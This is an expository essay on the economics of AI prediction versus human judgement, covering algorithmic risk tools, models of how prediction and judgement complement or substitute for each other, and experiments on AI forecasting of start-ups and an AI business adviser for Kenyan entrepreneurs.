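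Another objection is that even a calibrated model's errors can fall unequally on different groups. Suppose a tool rates everyone's risk as either 60% or 10%, and both figures are accurate for each of two groups of 1,000 people. It gives the high rating to 400 people in the first group and 200 in the second. In the first group, 160 of the 700 people who would do no harm get the high rating, or 23%. In the second, 80 of 800 do, or 10%. When the groups' underlying rates of harm differ, no imperfect tool can be calibrated for both and also wrongly flag the same share of harmless people in each.

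Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix these problems without giving up what makes the approach attractive. They would treat any such use as illegitimate unless its developer can justify it, which reverses the usual burden of proof. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say the approach fails "on its own terms" because it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its sellers promise.

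One reply to these objections is that people would otherwise make the same predictions, often less accurately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement can be noisy, biased and costly. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 2006 meta-analysis, covering 56 years of research, that found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than clinicians. Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm they overrode. Many of the objections also apply to human decisions. A judge who jails a defendant because he seems dangerous is also predicting his future, and if her predictions were calibrated, she would face the same trade-off between groups.

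The reply is convincing where an organisation has to make predictions and has shown that its tool predicts better than its staff, but it doesn't hold for every tool. Wang and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A formula using two facts about each defendant was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Where a short formula does nearly as well, a court that wants a statistical prediction could use one that defendants can read and dispute.

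The reply also doesn't help when prediction is the wrong approach. If defendants miss court dates because they forget them or can't get there, a court could send reminders or arrange transport for everyone. A more accurate forecast of who will fail to appear might distract the court from these measures. The health-cost algorithm could also have predicted costs more accurately than doctors and still have sent help to the wrong people.

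Putting the burden of proof on developers also has a drawback, because the existing process continues while they collect evidence. If judges are making worse decisions than a tool would, a three-year delay means three more years of those decisions. Wang and colleagues accept that the need for justification varies with the application. It should be greatest where a wrong prediction can put someone in jail, and much smaller where the worst result is an unnecessary phone call.

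## Judging what outcomes are worth as prediction improves

After an organisation chooses what an AI should predict, someone still has to judge what each possible outcome would be worth. This takes time and thought, and better predictions could make the effort more or less worthwhile. Economists call two things complements if having more of one raises the value of the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of the other, as with butter and margarine. If prediction and judgement are complements, a firm that buys a better AI should also spend more time judging what outcomes are worth, but it can spend less if they are substitutes.

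In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues model how prediction and judgement contribute to a decision. A person chooses between a safe action, which always pays the same, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on an uncertain state of the world, such as whether demand is strong. Prediction reveals the state. Judgement reveals what the risky action would be worth in a particular state, but it takes time. Standard decision theory leaves this step out by assuming that people already know their payoffs.

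### Two decisions by the same owners

These two examples use invented figures in thousands of pounds, with doing nothing worth 0. A couple who own a shop are thinking of opening another. Demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. If it is weak, they lose 200. If it is strong, the shop will make money but leave them little time for anything else. After thinking about it, they will value that outcome at either 150 or −50, which seem equally likely beforehand.

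Judgement and prediction are complements in this example, because working out what a busy shop is worth helps the owner only if they can predict demand. Without a prediction, they wouldn't open even if they concluded that a busy shop was worth 150, since the expected payoff would be 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25. With a perfect prediction, they would consider opening only when demand was going to be strong, which is half the time. If they hadn't thought about the payoff, they would value a busy shop at its average of 50 and expect to gain 0.5 × 50 = 25. If they had, they would open only if it was worth 150, which has a probability of 0.5, and would expect to gain 0.5 × 0.5 × 150 = 37.5.

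The couple might also launch a product under their own name. It has a 60% chance of success, which would be worth 100. Failure would be worth either −20 or −200, depending on how much they mind the damage to their reputation, and again the two seem equally likely. With no prediction and no further thought, they would launch it and expect to gain 60 − 0.4 × 110 = 16. If they first worked out how much they would mind, they would launch only if failure was worth −20, and would expect to gain 0.5 × (60 − 8) = 26. With a perfect prediction, they would launch only if the product was going to succeed, so judgement and prediction are substitutes here because they would no longer need to know how bad failure would be.

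| | Gain without judgement | Gain with judgement | Value of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, no prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop, perfect prediction | 25 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Product, no prediction | 16 | 26 | 10 |
| Product, perfect prediction | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Judgement has value only if it could change the choice, and prediction affects which discoveries could change it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to people who play safe by default. Without a prediction, only a hidden opportunity could persuade them to take the risk. Once they have a prediction that the state is good, they take the risk anyway, and only a hidden cost could stop them. Prediction therefore substitutes for judgement about opportunities and complements judgement about costs. For instance, working out whether a busy shop was worth 50 or 250 would gain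 the couple 12.5 without a prediction and nothing with one.

This suggests that better AI will make people more useful for spotting reasons to hold back and less useful for spotting reasons to go ahead. But that depends on people playing safe by default. The couple would launch their product even if they had no information, and in their case a prediction removes the value of judging a cost.

### How hard the judgement is

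The time judgement takes also matters. Let q be the share of the payoff that remains after the delay of judging one state, so q = 0.9 means the delay reduces the payoff by 10%. Suppose the safe action has a payoff of 100 and there are two equally likely states. In each state, the risky action is equally likely to have a payoff of 150 or 0.

A person with a perfect prediction has to judge only the state that is coming. Half the time she finds that the risky action is worth 150 in that state, and otherwise she takes the safe 100, so her expected payoff is 125q. Without a prediction, she starts by judging one state. If the risky action is worth 0 there, she stops and takes the safe 100. Otherwise she judges the other state too, and takes the risk only if the action is worth 150 in both. Her expected payoff without a prediction is therefore 50q + 62.5q². She can also skip judgement and take 100.

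| q | Payoff with prediction | Payoff without prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 112.5 | 100 | 12.5 |
| 0.93 | 116.3 | 100.6 | 15.7 |
| 0.96 | 120 | 105.6 | 14.4 |
| 1.00 | 125 | 112.5 | 12.5 |

When judgement is very slow, nobody bothers with it, and predictions have no value. As judgement gets quicker, predictions become more valuable, up to a q of about 0.93. Beyond that they become less valuable, because someone who can judge quickly has time to think through both states. Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result by saying that prediction and judgement are complements if judgement isn't too difficult, but their own proof shows that the two are substitutes at the top of the range. The popular claim that AI will make human judgement more valuable is therefore true in this model only for judgement of intermediate difficulty.

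Their two papers also differ on whether a designer should prefer an AI that makes predictions more often or one that is more reliable when it does. Better judgement favours reliability in the 2019 chapter, but in the 2018 paper, better judgement about hidden costs often favours frequency. This is because a person who is good at spotting reasons to choose the safe option has some protection against predictions that are wrongly favourable. An organisation would need to know what its staff are good at judging before choosing between the two.

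### Automation once judgement can be written down

Real decisions involve many possible states, and an AI can recognise only some of them. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims. In 600, the AI recognises the type of claim, and the firm has seen enough similar claims to have written down what to do, so the AI can handle them alone. In another 250, the AI recognises the type but the firm hasn't settled on what to do, so a person has to judge. In the last 150, the AI can't identify the type, so the firm uses a standard response, which a machine can also apply.

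In this account by Agrawal and colleagues, people handle the claims that the AI recognises but the firm has no rule for. A better AI that recognised 50 more of the 150 obscure claims would raise the number people handle from 250 to 300. But the firm could study their decisions and write new rules, and if these covered 100 claims, the number would fall to 200. Better prediction can therefore lead to more human judgement or less, depending on how quickly the firm can turn judgement into rules. On this view, self-driving cars became possible because people can easily describe what a car should do once it has predicted what is around it. If claims became more varied and the AI didn't improve, more of them would get the standard response, and both prediction and judgement would be worth less.

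The model implies that the most obscure cases may be among the easiest to automate, contrary to the usual advice to leave complex work to people. This result assumes that a person can't tell the obscure claims apart either. A claims officer with private information, perhaps from phoning the claimant, often can, and a standard response would make no use of what she knows.

### Leaving some decisions unwatched

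A manager may sensibly let an AI make decisions that she would have made better. Suppose she oversees supplier contracts and office purchases, and each category has ten hidden problems a year. Catching one saves £10,000 on a contract and £2,000 on a purchase. If she watches only the contracts, she catches eight of their problems and saves £80,000. If she watches both, her attention is divided, so she catches six problems of each kind and saves £72,000. She should leave the purchases to the AI, even though watching them would have saved £12,000 on purchases.

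Agrawal and colleagues describe this as the AI having real authority over the purchases, while the manager keeps formal authority. In their model, she should watch even fewer kinds of decision if the high-stakes ones become more common. This manager is doing what is best for the firm, unlike a reviewer who has automation bias or stops checking to save effort. If an auditor found a bad purchase that she would have caught, the auditor would also need to count what she would have missed in the contracts by checking purchases before concluding that she had neglected her job.

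### Andrea Prat's comment

Prat (2019), replying to the 2019 chapter in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, agrees that assuming people know their payoffs is highly unrealistic, and gives the example of university admissions. An AI trained on past students' records could predict applicants' grades fairly accurately. But the university doesn't know how admitting people with high grades affects its long-term aims, which depend on whether its graduates become inspiring, successful and ethical people. Prat expects cheaper prediction to make university leaders ask harder questions about that link, and argues that analysing big data can't answer those questions.

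The university also has to decide what to reward its admissions staff for. Students' grades are easy to measure but may have little to do with what the university wants, much as predicted cost was a poor guide to which patients needed help. The university's academic reputation is closer to what it wants, but the staff's contribution to it is hard to assess, and rewarding them for it gives them little incentive to adopt AI. Prat suggests that organisations should reward judgement more as prediction gets cheaper. Applicants will also adapt to whatever the AI selects for, and the university has no data on how they will behave under a system it hasn't introduced.

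Part of Prat's example is a prediction problem, however. Several decades of records might help show whether students with high grades become successful graduates, but they can't settle how much money the university should give up to produce more ethical graduates. Similarly, the bank in the card-fraud example needs to know what it costs to refuse a legitimate payment, and an AI could predict how many customers would leave as a result. Better AI can therefore take over some of what these economists call judgement without settling any question of values.

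### Whether an AI can learn the rest

In Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 model, only people can judge, but in their 2018 paper they explain how an AI might learn to do it. Each time a person rejects a risky action because of a hidden cost, the AI gets an example, and with enough examples it could learn when such costs arise. The organisation might sometimes have to hide the AI's predictions, because people who see them have less reason to look for hidden opportunities, which would leave the AI with few examples of that kind of judgement. Agrawal and colleagues also note that some events are too rare to learn from, that people may refuse to share the data, and that staff who expect the AI to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training.

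Even with plenty of data, past choices alone don't reveal values. For example, the loan officer who feared blame for a failed override refused applicants with a risk above 4.8%. An AI that studied her choices could wrongly conclude that a default costs the bank £12,000 instead of £6,000, or that she overestimates everyone's risk, because either would produce the same cut-off. To choose between these explanations, the designer also needs information about her beliefs and incentives.

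The designer could ask her. She may well state the bank's own figure of £6,000, which would show that something else is affecting her decisions. But people often haven't worked out an answer. The couple, for example, don't yet know whether they would enjoy running a busy shop. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose that algorithms could act as thought partners and help people get closer to "reflective equilibrium", meaning what they would choose after their most careful thought with all the available information. It would be hard to tell whether such an AI had helped someone find her own view or given her a new one. People anchor on suggested grades and diagnoses, and they may have even less to check a suggestion against when it concerns their own values.

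The effect of small errors in an AI's values depends on what it is deciding. If an AI valued the bank's loss from a default at £5,000 instead of £6,000, it would approve applicants with a default risk of up to 10.7% instead of 9.1%. Only applicants whose risk fell between those figures would get a different decision, and each would cost the bank at most about £107 on average. For a narrow, repeated decision like this, learned values may be good enough.

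An AI given a wider role needs values closer to those of the people it acts for. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that a person who delegates every decision to an AI needs its values to match hers almost perfectly, even if both are rational and she can see how it reasons. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares setting an AI's goal to writing a contract, which can never cover every circumstance, so designers can't be sure what the AI is pursuing. It also cites experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This is evidence that the models' preferences are consistent, but those preferences may still differ from those of the organisation using them.

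### Keeping values separate from predictions

A bank can build its payoffs into an AI that recommends approving or refusing each loan, or it can have the AI report a calibrated probability of default and apply a cut-off afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, recommends the second approach if the organisation's objectives may change. If better collateral cut the loss on a default to £3,000, the cut-off would rise to 16.7%, and a bank with calibrated probabilities could apply it the same day. However, Gans finds that building the payoffs into the AI can be better if people apply the cut-off badly.

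Payoffs also affect how developers should train the AI. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, argue that maximising overall accuracy is generally not best, because an AI's value depends on the decision it informs. A bank that lends to everyone whose default risk is below 9.1% gains nothing from an AI that is better at telling a 1% risk from a 3% risk, but gains from one that is better at telling 7% from 11%. Someone therefore has to judge at least some of the payoffs before the AI makes its first prediction.

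*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) extends the three economists' original theory to people who improve a piece of work step by step with a tool such as generative AI. It adds opportunity judgement, the ability to spot something worth doing next. Suppose each improvement is worth 10. Someone who spots another improvement half the time makes one on average, worth 10, while someone who spots one 80% of the time makes four, worth 40. If a tool raises the value of each improvement to 12, the first person gains 2 and the second gains 8.

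In this model, opportunity judgement always complements the tool. Payoff judgement, the ability to choose the right action once the facts are known, complements it only if people succeed more often with the tool. They may not, because they put in less effort when they have it. There is little direct evidence. In one experiment that Agrawal and colleagues cite, an AI tool helped weaker university debaters make clearer arguments and helped stronger ones with credibility and refutation. They read this as the tool replacing skill in execution and adding to judgement, but the experiment didn't measure the two separately.

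They also argue that better tools could make full automation less attractive. People have to specify an automated system's judgement in advance, so it misses some opportunities that a person would notice. In the example, a system that spotted another improvement 72% of the time instead of 80% would make about 2.6 improvements instead of four, and would have to gain about 56% more from each to match the person. A better tool makes each of the person's improvements more valuable, so the automated system would have to gain even more from each of its own. But this assumes that the automated system's judgement doesn't improve along with the tool. If the same advances in AI improve both, automation could become more attractive.

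### Who chooses the goals

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, compare AI to an island of millions of geniuses who are expert in every kind of computer work. If AI becomes that capable, it could probably also learn to estimate what people want. Many supposed judgements are questions of fact, and people's values may be regular enough to learn from what they do and say. Human judgement is also biased. The same economists acknowledge in their 2018 paper that their model treats it as accurate despite these biases, and that some decisions might improve if people exercised less of it.

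The main reply is that somebody has to choose an organisation's goals and answer for them, however well an AI can predict that choice. Suppose three of a bank's five directors would keep lending to local shops even if it cost £200,000 a year. An AI might correctly predict the three-to-two vote, but people had to choose the bank's rule that a majority decides. The directors might also change their minds after hearing each other, and the AI would then have predicted the views they held before the meeting. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make a related argument about AI agents in a 2026 paper. They argue that someone still has to check whether a result matches the original intention and is worth accepting responsibility for, according to the summary *When AI makes execution cheap verification captures the value*.

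This is a good argument about authority, but it doesn't establish that people will value outcomes more accurately than an AI would. It also doesn't mean that the person who now makes the prediction should make the judgement. Agrawal and colleagues question whether a radiologist is the best person to weigh up a biopsy when an AI estimates a one-in-three chance that a patient's liver mass is malignant. The patient has a strong claim to be consulted, because they have to live with the result.

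The reply also allows an AI to draft a statement of goals for people to approve. A director who approved such a draft in two minutes would formally own the goals, just as a rushed loan officer formally makes the decision.

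## What AI does to strategic decisions by entrepreneurs, investors and managers

A bank makes thousands of loan decisions a year, but its directors may decide only once in a decade whether to enter a new country. That makes their strategic judgement very hard to measure. Suppose good directors choose the better of two options 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the formula used earlier for audits, a researcher would need about 150 decisions to distinguish their judgement from chance. A board that made three major decisions a year would take 50 years to make that many.

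The results also arrive slowly, and other things affect them. A new branch network may take five years to show a profit, by which time the economy has changed and different managers may be running it. If the board decides against expanding, it never learns what would have happened.

A bank's directors have to generate their own strategic options, such as buying a local lender or offering only an app, whereas a loan officer already has two, approving or refusing the loan. The directors then evaluate their options by forecasting the results and judging what those results would be worth. They choose one, and their staff carry it out. AI could help with one of these steps and do harm at another. Generating and evaluating options are the easiest steps to study, because someone can score a plan the week it is written, while the profit from following it takes much longer to appear.

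### Business plans that AI writes and scores

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who worked on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did as well as pairs without it. Business and engineering students scored the proposals using the company's criteria, so the experiment measured how promising the ideas looked at an early stage but not what any product later earned.

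*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) studied how AI writes and evaluates business plans, using material from a start-up accelerator (a programme that supports young companies) and a start-up competition. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay introducing a journal issue, cites this work as evidence that AI can rival experienced professionals at producing plausible strategies. Felipe Csaszar also co-wrote the essay, so it isn't an independent assessment of the work. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports that the AI's assessments of start-up pitches had a correlation of 0.52 with those of venture capitalists.

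*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared how several language models and human experts ranked business models. One study used 60 that an AI had generated, and the other used 60 that people had entered in a competition. Single evaluations by the AI were often inconsistent and biased. When Doshi and colleagues combined many evaluations from different language models, prompts and assumed roles, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

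Combining evaluations helps because random errors cancel out, but any error that all the evaluations share remains. If a model overrates confident prose, the average of 100 of its scores will too.

Neither comparison with experts establishes that the AI can recognise a good business, because the experts may be wrong. Let a be the correlation between the AI's scores and the experts', and e the correlation between the experts' scores and later success. The correlation between the AI's scores and success can then be anywhere in the range

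ae ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − e²)].

If a is 0.52 and e is 0.3, the range runs from −0.66 to 0.97. The AI could forecast very well, or so badly that an investor would do better to reverse its ranking. Only comparing its ranking with what happened to the businesses can narrow the range.

### Forecasting which ventures will raise money

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde made such a comparison in the autumn of 2025. They used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay towards products that companies have yet to make. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so the data could not have included the results. The researchers put every forecast in a public archive before anyone knew the results.

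An AI turned each project's page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far. Nineteen language models then predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more. They judged each pair in both orders, in case the order affected their answers. Each of 346 managers made three of these comparisons, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or the internet. The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as investment banking or consulting, so they don't represent the best professional investors.

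| | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by top five picks, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The paper's introduction reports that the best investor got roughly 60% of pairs right, but the 67% in its detailed results fits the correlation of 0.45 better.

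The gap between Gemini and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, which nobody could have known beforehand. The average model had a correlation of 0.51, only a little above the best investor's. Comparing the average model with the average of the three investors, which was 0.28, may be fairer. On a second set of 26 projects, which the researchers gave only to the models, correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 were again among the strongest.

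The managers' ranking was poor overall, but it identified the biggest successes better than the best investor did. An investor who can back only five ventures should care more about finding those successes than about the order of the failures. But the largest project raised $481,926, about 41% of the total for the true top five, so a ranking that put it sixth could score no more than 59% on this measure. Thirty projects are too few to tell whether someone is good at spotting such successes or got lucky with one.

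The experiment also shows that a firm that chooses an AI because it agrees with its managers may reject the most accurate one. Llama 3.1 70B's ranking was closest to the managers', with a correlation of 0.81, but its correlation with the money raised was only 0.45. Gemini, the most accurate model, produced a ranking that had a correlation of just 0.23 with the managers'.

Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, below the 0.74 for Gemini alone, so the investor added nothing to the better single source. However, the two rankings were combined mechanically, and the investor had no private information to contribute. An investor who had met the founders or tried the product might have had some. The summaries also contained no pictures or video, which may have limited people more than it limited the models.

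The measured outcome was money raised within a few weeks. A venture can raise plenty of money and still fail to deliver its product or make a profit, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using such models to screen proposals than for letting them decide where to invest.

An accurate forecast may also stop being an advantage once competitors have it. The GPT-5 models, except the smallest, ranked the projects similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. If most investors relied on models like these, they would compete for the same ventures and bid up the price of a stake. Csaszar and colleagues expect the advantage to shift to firms that have their own data, frame the question differently or act on forecasts faster.

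### When people see the AI's view before choosing

In most organisations a person would see the AI's assessment and then decide. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, with 228 people who screened 48 early-stage innovations. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners, and that the researchers ran the experiment with MIT Solve, which looks for new solutions to social problems. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only its recommendation, and others also saw its written reasons.

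Lane and Boussioux report that written reasons led people to rely more on the AI's recommendations across 3,002 decisions. This fits earlier evidence that explanations often make reviewers more accepting without making them better at spotting errors. In a 2024 conference version of the study, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues add that screeners with AI were more likely to reject a proposal, especially on subjective criteria, and that the AI's reasons influenced both experts and novices.

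The results don't show whether this made the screening worse, because they cover who followed the AI and which proposals they rejected, but not how the innovations later performed. If the AI was right about the weak proposals, rejecting more of them saved time. But Lane and colleagues also found signs that written reasons may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential, which would be costly. Suppose each proposal that goes forward costs £20,000 to develop, and a rare success is worth £5 million. Rejecting ten more proposals saves £200,000, which is worthwhile only if the chance of losing a success among them is below 4%.

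In an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, summarised by the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division, managers evaluated strategic options under time pressure. Those with AI considered more factors, but their foresight was no better. They also felt more overloaded and felt less ownership of the decision.

This is surprising at first, because an earlier study cited by Csaszar and colleagues found that MBA students who considered more factors were better at predicting success on Kickstarter. But those students came up with the factors themselves, and a long list from an AI may not help someone who doesn't know how much weight each item deserves or has no time to work it out. The loss of ownership could also matter later, since managers who choose a strategy often have to persuade others to carry it out.

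### From advice to profit

Researchers can use a simulation to score a whole series of choices. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) ran 34 language models through Back Bay Battery, a business-school exercise in which players divide money between an existing product and a new technology over several periods. According to the project's website, *BBB Benchmark*, the researchers disguised identifying terms so that the models wouldn't recognise the exercise. Csaszar and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the models did better than human decision-makers. A simulation produces comparable scores quickly, but its rules are written in advance, and it leaves out problems such as employees misunderstanding the plan or resigning.

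Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, measured the effects of AI advice on real businesses. In 2023, they recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose firms ranged from fast-food stalls to poultry farms. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. They randomly gave 322 owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, which usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 got a standard business guide, which hardly any of them seem to have used.

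The researchers asked all the owners about revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times in the two months afterwards. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations, so a modest average benefit is still possible.

That average combined opposite results. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those above it may have done over 15% better. When Otis and colleagues adjust for having tested several effects, in their online appendix, the loss among weaker businesses and the difference between the groups are still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 for both). The gain among stronger businesses is less certain (p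 = 0.09).

#### Why stronger and weaker businesses diverged

The messages don't support the explanation that better owners asked better questions. Both groups asked about similar subjects, such as finance, farming and finding customers. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict an owner's group from her questions, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. With the adviser's answers, it was right 48% of the time.

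The owners used the answers differently. They received an average of about 24 suggestions each, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* explains that these included both generic ideas, such as cutting prices, and ideas suited to the particular business. When describing recent changes to their businesses, 39% of the weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with the adviser. Stronger owners described more specific changes. One had found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another had started renting out gaming accessories at an internet café.

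A price cut can easily reduce a shop's profit. Suppose a shop buys an item for 70 shillings and sells 100 a week at 100 shillings each, for a weekly profit of 3,000 shillings. If it cuts the price by 10%, it earns 20 shillings on each item instead of 30, so it has to sell 150 a week to make the same profit. Few small shops can expect a 10% discount to raise sales by half.

The same list of suggestions can therefore help one owner and hurt another. Suppose 6 of 24 suggestions would raise profit by 10% and the other 18 would lower it by 5%. An owner who tried one at random would lose 1.25% on average, while one who picked a good suggestion 60% of the time would gain 4%. This difference in selection may be why weaker owners did worse with AI in Kenya, although weaker consultants gained most from GPT-4 on the shoe tasks described earlier. The consultants had a fixed set of tasks that suited the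 AI, whereas the owners had to decide which of many possible changes to make.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't prove it. Otis and colleagues randomised access to the adviser, then analysed the choice of suggestions afterwards, and they call that analysis exploratory. Stronger businesses may have had more cash to act on a good idea, or more customers to benefit from it, even if their owners were no better at choosing. A new trial could test these explanations by giving every owner the AI and randomly offering some of them an experienced trader's help in selecting from its suggestions. If selection is the problem, the trader's help should benefit weaker businesses most.

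The owners reported their own revenue and profit, and two months is too short to show whether the businesses would survive. The adviser had only the information that each owner typed in. A current model with access to the accounts might detect that a shop couldn't afford a discount, but it would still need evidence on whether the discount would lead customers to buy more.

### Whether strategy needs theories that go beyond the data

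In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) argue that better data and better models won't close this gap, because AI predicts from past data whereas people can reason from a theory about what causes what. A strategist with a theory may believe something that existing data don't support, a mismatch they call a "data–belief asymmetry". She can then use the theory to choose an experiment that produces new data.

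Felin and Holweg use the example of heavier-than-air flight. In 1900, a forecaster who relied on the record of failed attempts had little reason to expect a powered aeroplane soon. The Wright brothers believed one was possible, divided the problem into parts such as lift and control, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. Felin and Holweg argue that people use such directed experiments to intervene in the world instead of extrapolating from it. A company that launches a product for which no market exists is in a similar position.

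The Wright brothers are a selective example, because we have forgotten most of the people whose beliefs also went against the data and who were wrong. Acting on an unlikely theory can still be sensible. Suppose a test costs £10,000, one theory in 100 is right, and a right one is worth £2 million. Each test then gains £10,000 on average. An AI that predicted failure every time would be 99% accurate, but a firm that ran only the tests it expected to succeed would never run any. As with loans, the payoffs matter as well as the probabilities, and someone also has to think of the theories.

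Those who disagree can point out that AI now does some of the thinking. Csaszar and colleagues mention systems that design proteins and generate new scientific hypotheses. Training on past text doesn't limit a model to repeating it, just as education doesn't limit people to repeating their teachers. With the right tools, a model can also propose an experiment, read the results and revise its hypothesis, which is close to what Felin and Holweg say people do.

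The Kickstarter results count against the broadest version of the sceptical claim. According to the EBSCO summary of Felin and Holweg's article, language models lack the forward-looking capacity needed for decisions under uncertainty. Yet several models predicted the reception of new products better than any of the people tested. Models that scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, also tended to predict better, which Csaszar and colleagues take as a sign that the models were reasoning and not retrieving facts. The evidence for this link is thin, because it comes from 19 models, and one of the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, outperformed larger models in the same family.

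However, the models only had to rank products that founders had already invented, whereas Felin and Holweg's strongest argument is about where options come from. Backers of technology projects may also want much the same things from one year to the next, so past patterns could be a good guide. Csaszar and colleagues accept that their setting may not require much of the theory-building that Felin and Holweg have in mind.

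The Kenyan trial is consistent with both positions. The AI adviser's most common kinds of suggestion, such as community engagement, market research and loyalty programmes, would apply to almost any shop, and the useful changes seem to have depended on owners who understood their own business. This is roughly what Felin and Holweg would predict. But some of those owners credited the AI with the specific idea that helped, and the AI was an early model with very little information.

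A direct test would give similar start-ups the same budget for experiments. Half would test their founders' hypotheses and half would test an AI's, and researchers would compare profit and survival after three years. If 50% of the companies testing founders' hypotheses survived, detecting an increase to 60% in the AI group would require about 300 companies in each group. The trial would be about the same size as the Kenyan one but would take much longer.

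Firms are unlikely to wait for the answer. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. A company might start by letting an AI rank new products on expected first-year sales, because it can check those forecasts within a year. If managers then fund only the top-ranked products, the AI's record will look excellent even though the company has dropped products that need five years to find a market.
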